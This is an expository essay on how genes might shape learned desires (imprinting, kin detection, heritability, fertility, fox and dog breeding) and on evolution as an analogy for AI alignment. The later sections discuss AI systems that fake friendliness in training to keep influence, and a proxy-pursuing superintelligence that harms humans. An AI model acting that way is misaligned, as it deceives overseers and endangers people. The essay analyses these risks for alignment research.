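A separate argument starts from the size of the genome. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compares it with the number of connections in a human brain. There are about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least $10^3$ connections each, which makes $10^{14}$ connections. To specify where one connection goes, a genome would have to pick out one neuron among $10^{11}$, and that takes about 37 bits. The whole wiring diagram would need

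$$10^{14}\times 37 = 3.7\times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

The human genome has about $3\times 10^9$ letters of two bits each, or $6\times 10^9$ bits in total, which is less than a gigabyte. Even if every letter described the brain's wiring, the genome would be about 600,000 times too small to specify all of it.

Small animals have enough room in their genomes to specify their brain wiring in full. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and its wiring is largely the same in every member of an inbred strain. A full table of those connections would take about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold 200 million. The human genome is too small to hold such a table for the human brain, so it has to specify rules for wiring instead.

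A small genome can specify a large structure if that structure has a short description. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", for example, will specify a grid of any size. In his reply to Miller, Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope inferred from the genome's size that a human brain must learn most of what it contains. Another reader of Miller's critique correctly objected that a program of a few gigabytes can produce much more than a few gigabytes of meaningful output. Still, a small genome can't produce on its own a large brain whose wiring has no short description. The size argument also can't exclude any particular desire. A connection from the concept of death to fear might take very few bits, if there were a predictable place to attach it.

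Zador himself uses the numbers to support nearly the opposite view, that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth and spiders are born ready to hunt, so they have little time to learn these skills. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the example of hatchling turtles, which head for the sea.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested how much skill can pass through such a small channel. They represented the brain with an artificial network of about 600,000 connections that learned to recognise handwritten digits, and the genome with a smaller network of about 2,000 parameters. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, the small one output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, trained the small one to reproduce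 the resulting connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one's approximation, and repeated the cycle.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before any further training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Shuffling the connections in the digit network reduced its accuracy to 10%, the level expected from guessing on either task. Its skill therefore depended on the particular wiring, not just on having connections of about the right strengths.

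This makes it easier to believe that genes could build a fairly discerning detector. But every input neuron in the large network stood for a fixed pixel, and every output neuron for a fixed answer. Turner would also expect genes to do well under those conditions, so the experiment isn't evidence that they can access a concept whose location is unpredictable. The built-in skill was also rather narrow, since a network that could read digits from the start learned to classify clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random connections.

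### Letting the brain find the concept

If genes can't locate a concept in advance, they may be able to set up learning that locates it later. Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher (Asterisk, *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*), has worked on this idea in detail. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala and acquires its contents during life, and a steering subsystem. The steering subsystem is basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify its circuits.

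In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes (2025) gives hunger as an example of innate steering. One group of neurons in the hypothalamus seems to respond to undernourishment by producing the sensation of hunger, making food more rewarding, and reducing fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. Genes can build these responses because information about the body's state reaches the hypothalamus by predictable routes.

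Social desires are harder to explain. Suppose Rita makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid. It stings, and Byrnes thinks the sting depends on an inborn desire to be liked and admired. But you recognise the insult only because you have learned a language, some politics and a good deal about Rita. How does activity in the neurons that encode this knowledge come to set off an inborn circuit? Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. Learning alone doesn't explain the connection, because learning needs a signal that indicates when the brain has got it right, and something has to produce that signal.

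His answer is a kind of learned predictor he calls a Thought Assessor. It receives input from the world model and sends its output along a fixed path to the steering subsystem. An inborn circuit trains it. Genes only have to specify the training circuit, the output path and the learning rule. They don't have to specify which neurons represent the insult, because learning strengthens the connections from whichever neurons turn out to be useful.

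Byrnes sketches how this might produce a small child's fear of strangers. The brainstem detects a nearby adult from simple cues of sight, sound and smell, and by default this causes fear. The predictors learn to predict fear when a particular man appears. If he stays for a while without anything bad happening, and the child has a new toy to play with, the fear subsides and the predictors learn to predict safety instead. On his next visit, their output suppresses the default fear, so the child feels safe with him even though the genome contains no description of him.

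The training signals can also come from inside the body. One of Turner's critics argued that evolution had dealt with most of the problem before there was a cortex. Organisms without neurons find food and avoid danger, so genes must already have been building systems that regulate the body towards useful states. When a learning brain evolved, it received signals from these older systems and learned to predict them. For example, a person learns to associate armed strangers with a state of alarm, so the mere thought of one sets off some of the same bodily reaction, without any gene having to locate the concept of an armed stranger.

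Turner conceded that he should have discussed the older systems more, but he asked for evidence that they give genes access to abstract concepts. These systems probably work well for hunger, pain and fright, each of which has a distinctive bodily state. It is less clear how they would help with unfairness, unless unfairness reliably produces such a state before a person has learned to mind it.

Byrnes thinks feelings about other people's feelings have another source. A predictor that has learned when to expect a blow to one's own stomach will also respond weakly when one sees someone else being hit, because the two ideas share some neurons. This gives the steering subsystem a faint signal of what the other person is feeling, which inborn circuits could respond to with sympathy, envy or pleasure at a rival's pain. Part of his argument is that he can't think of another way to build most social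 instincts.

Genes can also change what a brain learns by directing its attention. On a more recent view of the fear of snakes and spiders, the visual system gives extra attention to shapes like theirs, which makes people more likely to learn to fear them. Some psychologists used to think that people are born with these fears. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a preprint that Byrnes revised in 2026, presents what he calls a sketch, which combines involuntary attention with simple visual detectors, learning in the amygdala and changes in the rate of learning.

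### Imprinting

Mayr noted that a gosling follows the first suitable object it meets. The sensitive period for this imprinting is 13 to 16 hours after hatching. In nature the object is almost always the mother, but goslings have also imprinted on boots and boxes. Byrnes uses this behaviour to show how a crude detector could train a better one.

In Byrnes's account, a simple image processor in the gosling's midbrain responds to anything roughly like a mother. During the sensitive period its signal trains a predictor, which receives much richer visual information. He describes the mechanism in words, and the simplest learning rule that fits the description is

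$$\Delta w=\eta\,(g-p)\,x$$

Here $x$ is the activity of a neuron that responds to some feature of the scene, and $w$ is the strength of its connection to the predictor. The predictor's output is $p$. The crude detector's signal, $g$, is 1 when something mother-like is in view and 0 otherwise. The learning rate $\eta$ is positive during the sensitive period and zero afterwards.

Suppose a single neuron responds to the mother's markings, with $x=1$ whenever she is in view. If $w$ starts at zero and $\eta$ is 0.1, the predictor's output reaches 0.65 after ten glimpses and 0.96 after thirty. The weight for a neuron that responds to the straw in the nest also grows while the mother is there, but it shrinks whenever the straw is in view without her.

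After 16 hours the connections stop changing. If they kept changing, the gosling might end up following any goose, because the crude detector would respond to other geese too and train the predictor on them. Once learning has stopped, the predictor responds to one particular bird. Its output goes to the steering subsystem, which can reward the gosling for being near her and for planning to get there.

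Byrnes says he hasn't read the research on imprinting deeply, so his account shows that such a mechanism is possible, not that geese have it. The account does fit imprinting errors well. A gosling with normal genes and a normal brain will want to be near a boot if it spends those three hours with one.

Another of Turner's critics called the general method proxy matching and argued that it solves the problem of access. Genes build a simple detector whose signal correlates with the right concept at some early stage of learning. The learned circuit attaches to that signal and gradually takes over from the detector. His example was a chick, whose inborn detector responds to large, moving things that stay nearby. He thought sexual attraction might develop similarly from cues of body shape and face, which would explain why people can also be attracted to pictures. Empathy might begin with facial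 expressions and tones of voice.

Turner replied that imprinting doesn't undermine his argument, because the chick's detector uses sensory signals, which he had said genes could access. For harder cases, he asked what the detector is. For example, he hadn't found a plausible simple signal that would accompany the thought "this person is cheating me" reliably enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats.

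Much of this dispute is over the word "directly". Both sides accept that genes can influence what an animal wants by training a learned circuit with a simple signal from a detector. If that counts as access, genes have access to some learned concepts. But that access is limited, because the desire attaches to whatever set off the detector during training. The concept must also have a sign that a detector can pick up, and some concepts may not have one.

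### How people recognise brothers and sisters

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping close relatives, and children whose parents are closely related are more likely to inherit harmful conditions. So it would help people to know who their siblings are, but nobody can see relatedness directly. *The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) proposed that an inborn system estimates relatedness from cues, and that this estimate affects how much we help a person and how strongly we dislike the idea of sex with them.

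They argued that the brain can't simply learn which cues indicate relatedness. To learn that, a child would already need to know who her relatives are.

Lieberman and colleagues proposed that people use two cues to recognise their siblings. The first is seeing their mother care for a newborn, who among foragers is almost certainly a sibling. Only the older child can use this cue, because the younger one wasn't alive when the older one was a baby. Lieberman and colleagues expected younger siblings to rely on the second cue, the number of years the two had lived together while growing up.

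It would be unethical to assign children to families, so the researchers surveyed more than 600 people. Some reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. Others rated or ranked their disgust at sexual acts with a sibling, or ranked sibling incest between other people against 17 other wrongs. The researchers counted the cue from the mother as present if a person had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and was certain they had the same biological mother. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the number of years the two had lived together.

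| Measure | Cue from the mother absent | Cue from the mother present |
|---|---|---|
| Favours and willingness to donate a kidney | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, ranked | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, rated (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

Years together predicted both helping and aversion, but only for people who lacked the cue from the mother. Helping averaged 8.5 on a scale from 0 to 16 when the cue was present, however long the siblings had lived together, and 7.0 when it was absent. Without the cue, siblings needed 14 to 18 years together to reach the higher level.

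This counts against the simpler idea that people treat whoever is most familiar as kin, since familiarity should then matter in both groups. But the drop may have another cause. Pairs with the cue had always lived together from the younger one's birth, so their years together mostly reflect the age gap between them. In the other group, the number of years also separates full siblings from step-siblings who arrived late. Lieberman and colleagues also didn't ask whether anyone had watched their mother with a baby, but inferred it from the family's history.

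The cues and a person's beliefs disagree when someone has an older step-sibling or adoptive sibling they know to be unrelated. Among such people, years together still predicted helping (a correlation of 0.38) and men's disgust (0.47), though these figures come from only 22 and 16 pairs, and a conventional 95% interval around each would just include zero. In the larger sample of younger siblings, the researchers controlled for beliefs when testing the effect of years together, and vice versa. Years together still predicted aversion, but beliefs predicted almost nothing. Beliefs had the larger effect on helping, 0.29 against 0.12 for years together. So conscious knowledge of who is related to whom may influence whom we help, but it seems to have little effect on sexual aversion.

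If people use years together as a cue to kinship, they should sometimes mistake unrelated people for siblings. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in peer groups, and in Taiwan some families adopted a girl to raise as their son's future wife. Lieberman and colleagues report that people who grew up together in these ways married each other less often or, if they did marry, had fewer children and more divorce and infidelity. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* found that living together influenced sibling relations more than genetic relatedness did.

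Researchers disagree about whether the early years matter most. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* re-examines the kibbutz evidence for a sensitive period from birth to six, which rests on only 14 marriages within peer groups. In eight, the couple had joined the same group after the age of six, but in 12 they had joined it after the age of three, so the data could equally support a period that ends at three. Lieberman and colleagues found that total years together generally predicted people's reactions better than the age at which they began living together, though the two are closely correlated and therefore hard to separate.

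The study can't show how genes build the system. "My mother is caring for a newborn" is fairly complicated to detect, and the child must first recognise her mother. Perhaps one learned predictor helps train the next, so that early contact identifies the mother and closeness to her then identifies the baby. In a comment on his own account, Byrnes thought that aversion to childhood companions might work the way he had proposed for imprinting, but he wasn't sure.

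The same kind of chain could make a woman love the baby her daughter is nursing. It would attach her affection to a particular child she had met. A desire that led her to plan for more grandchildren would have to be about children who don't exist yet, and they can't set off any detector. This may be partly why people are often devoted to the grandchildren they have but do so little to get more.

### What heritability shows

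Miller's main evidence against Turner and Pope was that human values are heritable. The heritability of behavioural traits also tends to increase with age. On Miller's reading of Turner and Pope's view, genetic differences should instead matter less as people age, because genes set up a reward system before birth and upbringing then takes over.

Pope replied that the theory doesn't predict any particular level of heritability. His rough guess was that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait. The reward system also works throughout life. When engineers train an artificial agent by reinforcement learning, its first actions are random, but the reward function increasingly shapes its behaviour as training goes on.

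Byrnes made a similar point in reply to Miller. Suppose Alice's inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but she has a sheltered childhood and never hears any. She won't be an authoritarian child. By forty, she has met many people and read a lot, so she has had plenty of chances to find the ideas that suit her.

A small calculation shows how this raises heritability. Suppose that a trait varies only because of inborn rewards and the accidents of what people have come across, and that the two are independent. Then

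$$h^2=\frac{V_{\text{genes}}}{V_{\text{genes}}+V_{\text{experience}}}$$

If the variance in authoritarianism due to genes is 1 and the variance due to experience is 3, heritability is 25%. If people's experiences become more alike as they grow up and the variance due to experience falls to 1, heritability rises to 50%, even though no one's genes have changed and no gene refers to authoritarianism.

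A trait can therefore be highly heritable without any direct specification. A directly specified trait can also have zero heritability. If genes built the same blink reflex in everyone, there would be no genetic differences to explain any variation in it. Heritability is about why people differ, whereas Turner's argument is about how a brain comes to have a value at all.

Heritability needs careful interpretation even as an account of differences. Fuentes and Bird stress that it is a correlation and doesn't measure the relative contributions of nature and nurture (*Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure of complex human behavioral processes*, 2022). For instance, if children who find reading slightly easier get more books, a study may credit genes with a difference that the books largely produced.

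If people's values are partly heritable, the inborn machinery can't be identical in everyone. Miller also cited evidence that genes affect the structure of the whole cortex, not only the older regions beneath it. Byrnes accepts that genes largely fix the cortex's large-scale wiring, which would bias each area towards learning certain kinds of pattern, but he thinks the patterns themselves have to come from experience.

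Raising animals with foster mothers of another species is a better test of what genes can build without the usual experience. Zador describes closely related species of deer mice that dig very different burrows, some longer and more complex than others. Young raised this way dig like their biological parents, so they can't have copied the burrow from their foster mothers. But the experiment doesn't show whether their genes specify something like a plan of the burrow or only a few digging habits that produce it.

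## What humans and selectively bred animals ended up wanting

Humans can describe what they want, and many can now choose whether sex leads to children. Their choices are good evidence about the desires selection left them with. Animal breeding provides a different kind of evidence because a breeder, unlike natural selection, has a purpose and can decide which animals reproduce.

### Fertility today

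The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts global fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. Without migration, a rich country needs about 2.1 to keep its population steady, which allows for two children to replace two parents and a small margin for those who die young. MUFG's *Startling Math of TFR* (2026), a bank's note that uses United Nations estimates for this year, lists the 20 largest economies. Only Saudi Arabia, at 2.27, is above that level, and the lowest figure is 0.76.

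More children die young in poor countries, so the world needs more than 2.1 children per woman to replace its population. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put the global replacement rate at about 2.20 and think humanity has probably just fallen below it. The United Nations' central projection puts the drop two decades away. The estimates differ by only a few hundredths of a child per woman, and *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports that the two economists warn against treating 2026 as the exact date.

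Singapore's fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade, although it is one of the richest countries in Asia. If the rate stayed at 0.87 and nobody moved in or out, each generation would be about 41% as large as the one before. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick considered income, housing costs, childcare, women's education and urbanisation, and concluded that none of them explains the worldwide pattern. They suspect the cause is modern life in general, which makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

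Low fertility doesn't by itself show that people neglect their fitness, because parents with fewer children can invest more in each one, which might lead to more grandchildren in a dangerous world. But nearly all children in Singapore survive, so a couple who stop at one can hardly make up for not having a second by taking better care of the first.

Sperm donation is an even clearer missed opportunity. A donor can have children without the expense or work of raising them. British clinics may use one man's sperm for up to ten families, which would give him more children than almost any father in the country. A man who cared above all about spreading his genes would donate at a British clinic and then look for clinics abroad. Some men do behave like this, but they are unusual enough to make the news. A few have fathered very large numbers of children through donation, and some doctors have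 risked prison by secretly using their own sperm on patients.

### Success or failure?

The AI-safety researcher Nate Soares, who often writes with Yudkowsky, takes this behaviour as a warning. Even after people could reason about genetic fitness, they kept eating and having sex for other reasons, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. Soares expects something similar from an AI if its good behaviour in training comes from desires that only happened to produce that behaviour.

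He makes two claims, and the first is that people regularly give up fitness for other things they value. To show this, he imagines an offer to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that does the same job by calculation, for instance by making you settle where food is plentiful. The mechanism would account for longer-term effects than your tastes do, so your fitness would rise. The offer also corrects for any mates you might lose by having no feeling for beauty. Most people would presumably refuse.

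Soares also claims that if AIs valued goodness only in the way people value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He accepts that this claim is more controversial, and evidence about human fertility can't settle it.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, sees the same history as a success. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he counts copies of human genes and finds that humans outdo a typical great ape by more than a factor of 10,000. Population figures roughly support him. According to the United Nations, there were 8.2 billion people in 2024, which is more than 10,000 times the number of living gorillas or chimpanzees.

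Cannell adds that if intelligence tended to destroy the link between desire and reproduction, we might have found the ruins of earlier species that became intelligent and then stopped breeding. The absence of such ruins is weak evidence because, as far as anyone knows, humans are the only species on Earth to have become that intelligent, and we could still stop breeding.

Cannell later debated the question with a critic who writes as TekhneMakre, in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* There he put his argument in symbols. Let $B$ measure how well a state of the world satisfies human desires, and let $E$ measure human genetic fitness. People have spent their history changing the world from $W_0$ to $W_T$ in pursuit of $B$:

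$$W_T=\mathrm{opt}(W_0,B), \qquad E(W_T)\ \text{is large}$$

Since the result scores so well on $E$, Cannell concludes that the difference between $B$ and $E$ can't have done much harm so far.

TekhneMakre replied that population grew because people acquired technology, and that technology helps with almost any aim. To find out what people want, he would look at what they do once they no longer need power for something else. A reader of Cannell's essay similarly argued that the people with the most control over how many children they have tend to choose fewer.

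Cattle are another problem for judging success by numbers. *The Selfish Machine* puts humans and their livestock at more than 96% of the mass of all mammals, and a commenter on Cannell's essay notes that cattle outweigh humans. Cattle are numerous because people like beef and milk, so their number isn't evidence that cows want calves more than their wild ancestors did. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* says that, by some counts, evolution's main product is bacteria or trees.

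TekhneMakre's central objection concerns what natural selection does. It favours genes that become more common relative to the alternatives, and this needn't increase the number of anything. He imagines a gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, while each copy of it makes everyone in the species reproduce slightly less. To give this some invented numbers, let $p$ be the share of the population that carries the gene, and measure reproduction so that 1 keeps the population steady:

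$$w_{\text{carrier}}=1.05\,(1-0.2p), \qquad w_{\text{other}}=1-0.2p$$

Carriers always reproduce 5% more than non-carriers, so the gene spreads until everyone has it. By then average reproduction has fallen from 1 to 0.84, so the population shrinks by 16% every generation.

In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, Kaj Sotala, another participant in the debate, gives a similar example from nature, which he takes from a biology textbook. Some fruit bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which die and leave them more water. Soon every plant is a tree shaded by other trees, and it grows its trunk with energy it could have used for fruit. Each plant now has fewer offspring than the bushes had.

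Cannell answered that groups full of such genes die out, which favours defences against them. TekhneMakre thought far more selection happens within species than between them, though he conceded that selection comes closer to increasing total numbers while a species still has room to grow. If he is right about within-species selection, we can't use population size to judge whether people want what selection favoured.

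By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre no longer wanted to call humans "misaligned with evolution", because evolution has no aim to be misaligned with. He still thought evolution had selected very hard for one thing and produced minds that pursue other things.

### Is fitness what selection selects for?

Sotala thinks the usual argument goes wrong at its first step, because fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't what is selected for. He illustrates this with a breeder who likes pale moths. She starts with 100 moths, whose colour depends on one gene with a light and a dark version. She breeds from all 36 moths with two light copies, 36 of the 48 with one of each, and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies.

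If each chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the light copies go from 120 to 5,400 and the dark copies from 80 to 2,600. The light version therefore has a fitness of 45, the dark version has a fitness of 32.5, and the light version's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. The breeder was selecting for paleness. It would be odd to say that she was selecting for fitness, since the two fitness figures measure how strongly she selected for paleness.

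Selection works the same way when birds do the choosing. Most peppered moths in England used to be pale. When soot blackened some cities, dark moths were harder for birds to see and became the more common kind, and pale ones returned when the pollution fell. Sotala describes this as selection for paleness, then for darkness, then for paleness again.

*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each of four major definitions, including inclusive fitness. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* distinguishes definitions of natural selection that require a difference in fitness from those that refer to a trait's causal role.

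The AI researcher Leo Gao objected in a comment on Sotala's essay that the direction of causation matters. A breeder chooses a colour, and her choice determines which moths reproduce. In the wild, the surroundings determine which moths survive, and the common colour is a result. I think Gao's point holds up because someone who believed that evolution selected for survival and reproduction would have made the right prediction about moths in the sooty cities, unlike someone who believed that it selected for paleness.

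Sotala's argument is stronger when applied to individual minds. Selection could only act on particular appetites, fears and attachments, and people still have those. He lists the desires to have sex, to have children and to look after them, and he doubts that contraception has disconnected any of these from reproduction. Long before modern contraception, foragers who had more babies than they could feed or carry killed or abandoned some of them. He cites *The Anthropology of Childhood* on the Ache of Paraguay, who disposed of about a fifth of their children, and on the Ayoreo of Bolivia, among whom 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide during one period of fieldwork. Cannell notes that devices like the condom are at least 5,000 years old.

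Farmers' children can work, and farmers have larger families than foragers. Sotala concludes that people have always weighed children against other things, and that modern conditions again favour small families. Most people still want children. In a 2022 survey he cites, 22% neither had nor wanted any.

This usefully corrects the idea that our ancestors wanted only sex and had babies by accident, but it explains modern birth rates less well. A forager who gave up a newborn to keep an older child alive may have had more surviving children as a result, and no forager population could have lasted if its women averaged fewer than about two children who reached adulthood. Parents in Singapore who stop at one child, by contrast, aren't saving that child from starvation. As Gao put it, the old desires persist, but they now lead to fewer children.

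Sotala accepts that old desires can have new effects, but he rejects the stronger claim that behaviour in new conditions becomes unrecognisable. A parent from 10,000 years ago would find much about a modern family strange but would recognise the parents' love for their child.

### Traits and molecules

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) defends humans on different grounds, disputing Soares and Yudkowsky's claim that most people care about love, family and children but not about their genes. It argues that natural selection spreads heritable traits, and that DNA is only the material that happens to store them. An animal that packed extra copies of its genome into every cell would easily make far more DNA, but it would have no more offspring. So people who want there to be others like themselves in the future do want their genes to spread, in the sense that matters to biology.

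This weakens another of Soares's thought experiments. He asks whether you would stop loving your children if they gave up their genomes and moved to silicon. Most parents presumably wouldn't, but if selection is about traits, the children might still be passing on the traits that selection favours.

The essay is right about molecules, but its conclusion about desire doesn't follow so easily. Selection favours variants that become more common than their rivals, whereas someone who wants humanity to continue can be just as satisfied by the neighbours' children as by their own. TekhneMakre says he would feel revulsion at a humanity made up only of copies of himself, although that would spread his genes about as widely as possible.

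A commenter on the essay observed that people have babies much faster than chance would predict and much more slowly than they could. He thought that whether this counts as alignment was a matter of interpretation, but said he would probably call an AI with the same relation to its training signal misaligned.

Much of the dispute comes down to what one counts:

| Yardstick | Evidence | Result so far |
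|---|---|---|
| Size of the species | 8.2 billion people, far more than any other great ape | Very good |
| Each person's offspring, compared with what was possible | Small families, deliberate childlessness, few sperm donors | Poor for nearly everyone |
| What people want | Most have or want children, but few want as many as possible | Mixed |

Cannell prefers the size of the species because he expects many AIs to share power, so their individual quirks would largely cancel out. If the quirks are independent, the average quirk of 100 AIs is about a tenth as large as that of one. But copies of a single network share the same quirks, so averaging does not reduce them. Cannell grants that his comparison breaks down if one AI takes over. He likens this to a medieval person gaining magical powers and remaking the world, and puts the chance that human fitness would still do reasonably well at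 between 50% and 90%. He considers the remaining risk high.

What individuals want and do is a better guide to how one trained mind will act when it gets new options. On that evidence, selection left people with a real but limited desire for children that competes with many other desires.

Selection is still acting on that desire. Cannell argues that if people stopped reproducing, genes that made some of them want offspring more consciously would become more common. A variant that gave its carriers 10% more children would need about 48 generations, or more than a thousand years, to spread from 1% of the population to half of it, whereas Singapore's fertility fell by 30% in ten years.

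### The Siberian foxes

Nobody chose what humans should want, but in 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment in Siberia to breed foxes for tameness. He started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described the first 40 years in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

An experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, once a month from the age of one month. When the foxes were seven or eight months old, the researchers sorted them into classes. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the middle class put up with handling but weren't friendly, and those in the top class wagged their tails and whined. The researchers usually bred from no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They didn't train the foxes and kept human contact short, so that differences in tameness would come mainly from genes.

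By the sixth generation, some fox pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. The researchers put them in a new class, the "elite". This class made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70% to 80% when Trut wrote, after 30 to 35 generations.

The foxes' development suggests how this happened. Ordinary farm fox pups begin to fear unfamiliar things at about six weeks, but the selected pups didn't until nine weeks or later, which gave them more time to get used to people. Their stress hormone levels also fell, and after 12 generations were little more than half those of unselected foxes. Belyaev's team scored only how foxes reacted to a hand, but their selection seems to have changed when and how easily a pup learned whom to trust. This is roughly what we would expect if genes shape desires mostly through dispositions, as with the gosling's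 short imprinting period.

Trut also reported floppy ears, curly tails and white patches. Many biologists took these as evidence that selecting for tameness alone produces a set of traits known as the domestication syndrome. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2020) disputed this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the nineteenth century. Some of the supposed side effects, including white patches, had appeared in farmed foxes long before the Siberian experiment.

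Lord and colleagues don't deny that Belyaev's selection made the foxes friendlier. But he started with foxes that people had already been breeding, so the percentages can't show how quickly selection could make a wild fox friendly. Earlier breeders may already have kept many of the genetic variants that he then made common.

The test also limited what Belyaev could select for, because it measured only how a fox treated someone reaching towards it with food. An elite fox wants people's company and attention, but nothing in the test favoured foxes that cared whether those people were well.

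### Breeding people for friendliness

The AI-alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks breeding is a better comparison for machine learning than natural selection, mainly because engineers can deliberately shape training. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he imagines humans being bred for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). He thinks this would quite likely produce friendly and corrigible people, at least across the range of behaviour that humans show today. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the programme carefully and continuously, he thinks it might plausibly fail only at a level "very far beyond current human abilities".

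The first part of this is believable. Suppose someone could measure friendliness, genes accounted for 40% of the variation in it, and only the friendliest fifth had children. By the breeders' equation, the average would rise by about 0.56 standard deviations a generation. After four generations, the average person would be friendlier than almost 99% of people today. People that friendly already exist, so we have some idea of how they behave. Further breeding would produce people unlike anyone alive, and Christiano's second claim is about minds that are also far more capable. He says he is mostly stating his disagreements without argument, so this one is best read as an informed guess.

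In his essay, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that, above some level of ability, AIs with very different motives would all do well in training, because doing well helps them keep their influence. The same problem could affect his breeding programme. Unlike a fox, which doesn't know that biting a hand will stop it from being bred, a clever person would know what the examiners were looking for and could act friendly in order to have children. The programme would then select partly for friendliness and partly for skill at faking it.

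Christiano's breeders have an advantage because they can study each generation before the next one becomes much more capable. He expects AI training to offer the same opportunity, since engineers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. This is enough only if the breeders can detect faked friendliness while they are still at least as clever as the people they are testing.

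### Dogs and their owners

In 2026, another writer argued at greater length for the breeding comparison, using dogs as the main example. Breeders choose both which animals reproduce and the environment those animals must do well in. AI developers similarly choose the text a model learns from and the tasks they score it on. The writer argues that because dogs adapted to life with people, the interesting question is how well they behave towards people, and that it is a mistake to ask whether they want to maximise their genetic fitness.

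Dogs are a fairly encouraging example of how selection can shape inner values. They release oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, when they see human faces, and they have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves do. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people without provocation, and most of those that do are breeds people selected for aggression.

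The writer also contrasts a breeder's freedom with the difficulty of raising a child. A child's inborn rewards are already in place, and some encourage bad behaviour. Humiliating someone or cheating can feel good, for example. Parents can punish cruelty, but they can't stop a child from enjoying it. A breeder can favour animals that don't enjoy cruelty, and an AI developer can choose what to reward from the start.

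Dogs are a less clear example than this suggests, because people have bred them to herd sheep, guard houses, catch rats and win shows, and friendliness was often only one of several aims. The writer also recognises that a dog's affection is not the same as concern for human welfare. A superintelligent dog might love having an owner and use its intelligence to create a better one, who never went to work and always wanted to play. It might then ignore the humans it already had, alter them against their will, or kill them to make room for a world of happy dogs and ideal owners.

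The imagined dog still has the affection that breeders gave it, but it has found something that satisfies that affection better than people do, much as artificial sweeteners satisfy a sweet tooth. The writer answers that breeders who were making dogs more intelligent would also have time to select for better aims, and could stop often to check the results. That seems sensible, but the breeders would need a test to distinguish a dog that cares about people from one that likes what people currently provide.

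A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, raised a different worry, speaking for himself. Tigers hunt by stealth, but their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection did not remove the bright orange that is obvious to humans. He expects AI training to leave similar features in place wherever developers don't know what to check. A breeder at least starts with a familiar animal and knows roughly how it varies.

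Even that familiarity has not always protected the animals. People bred pugs and bulldogs for flat faces, which also made it hard for the dogs to breathe.

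## How gradient training resembles natural selection and how it differs

The comparison with breeding reflects the fact that AI developers can choose what they reward. A more pessimistic argument compares training with natural selection, and is probably the best-known reason to expect a trained AI to end up with the wrong desires.

### The argument from evolution to AI

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) listed reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would kill everyone. Several of the reasons appeal to human evolution. He and Soares made the same appeal in chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the chapter is meant to counter the intuition that developers will get friendly AIs if they keep selecting AIs that respond in a friendly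 way.

In premises, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for inclusive fitness and nothing else.
2. People came to want things that had gone along with fitness, such as sweet food and sex, and new technology later separated these things from fitness.
3. Gradient descent is the same sort of process, because it makes blind changes inside a system to improve the system's outward behaviour.
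4. Human evolution is the only case anyone has observed in which such a process produced general intelligence.
5. So an AI that becomes generally intelligent through training will probably pursue something other than what its developers trained it for.

In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares stressed the role of technology. The food our ancestors pursued differed only slightly from what was good for them, but the difference became large once people could make Oreos. He expects the helpfulness of today's AIs to break down in a similar way.

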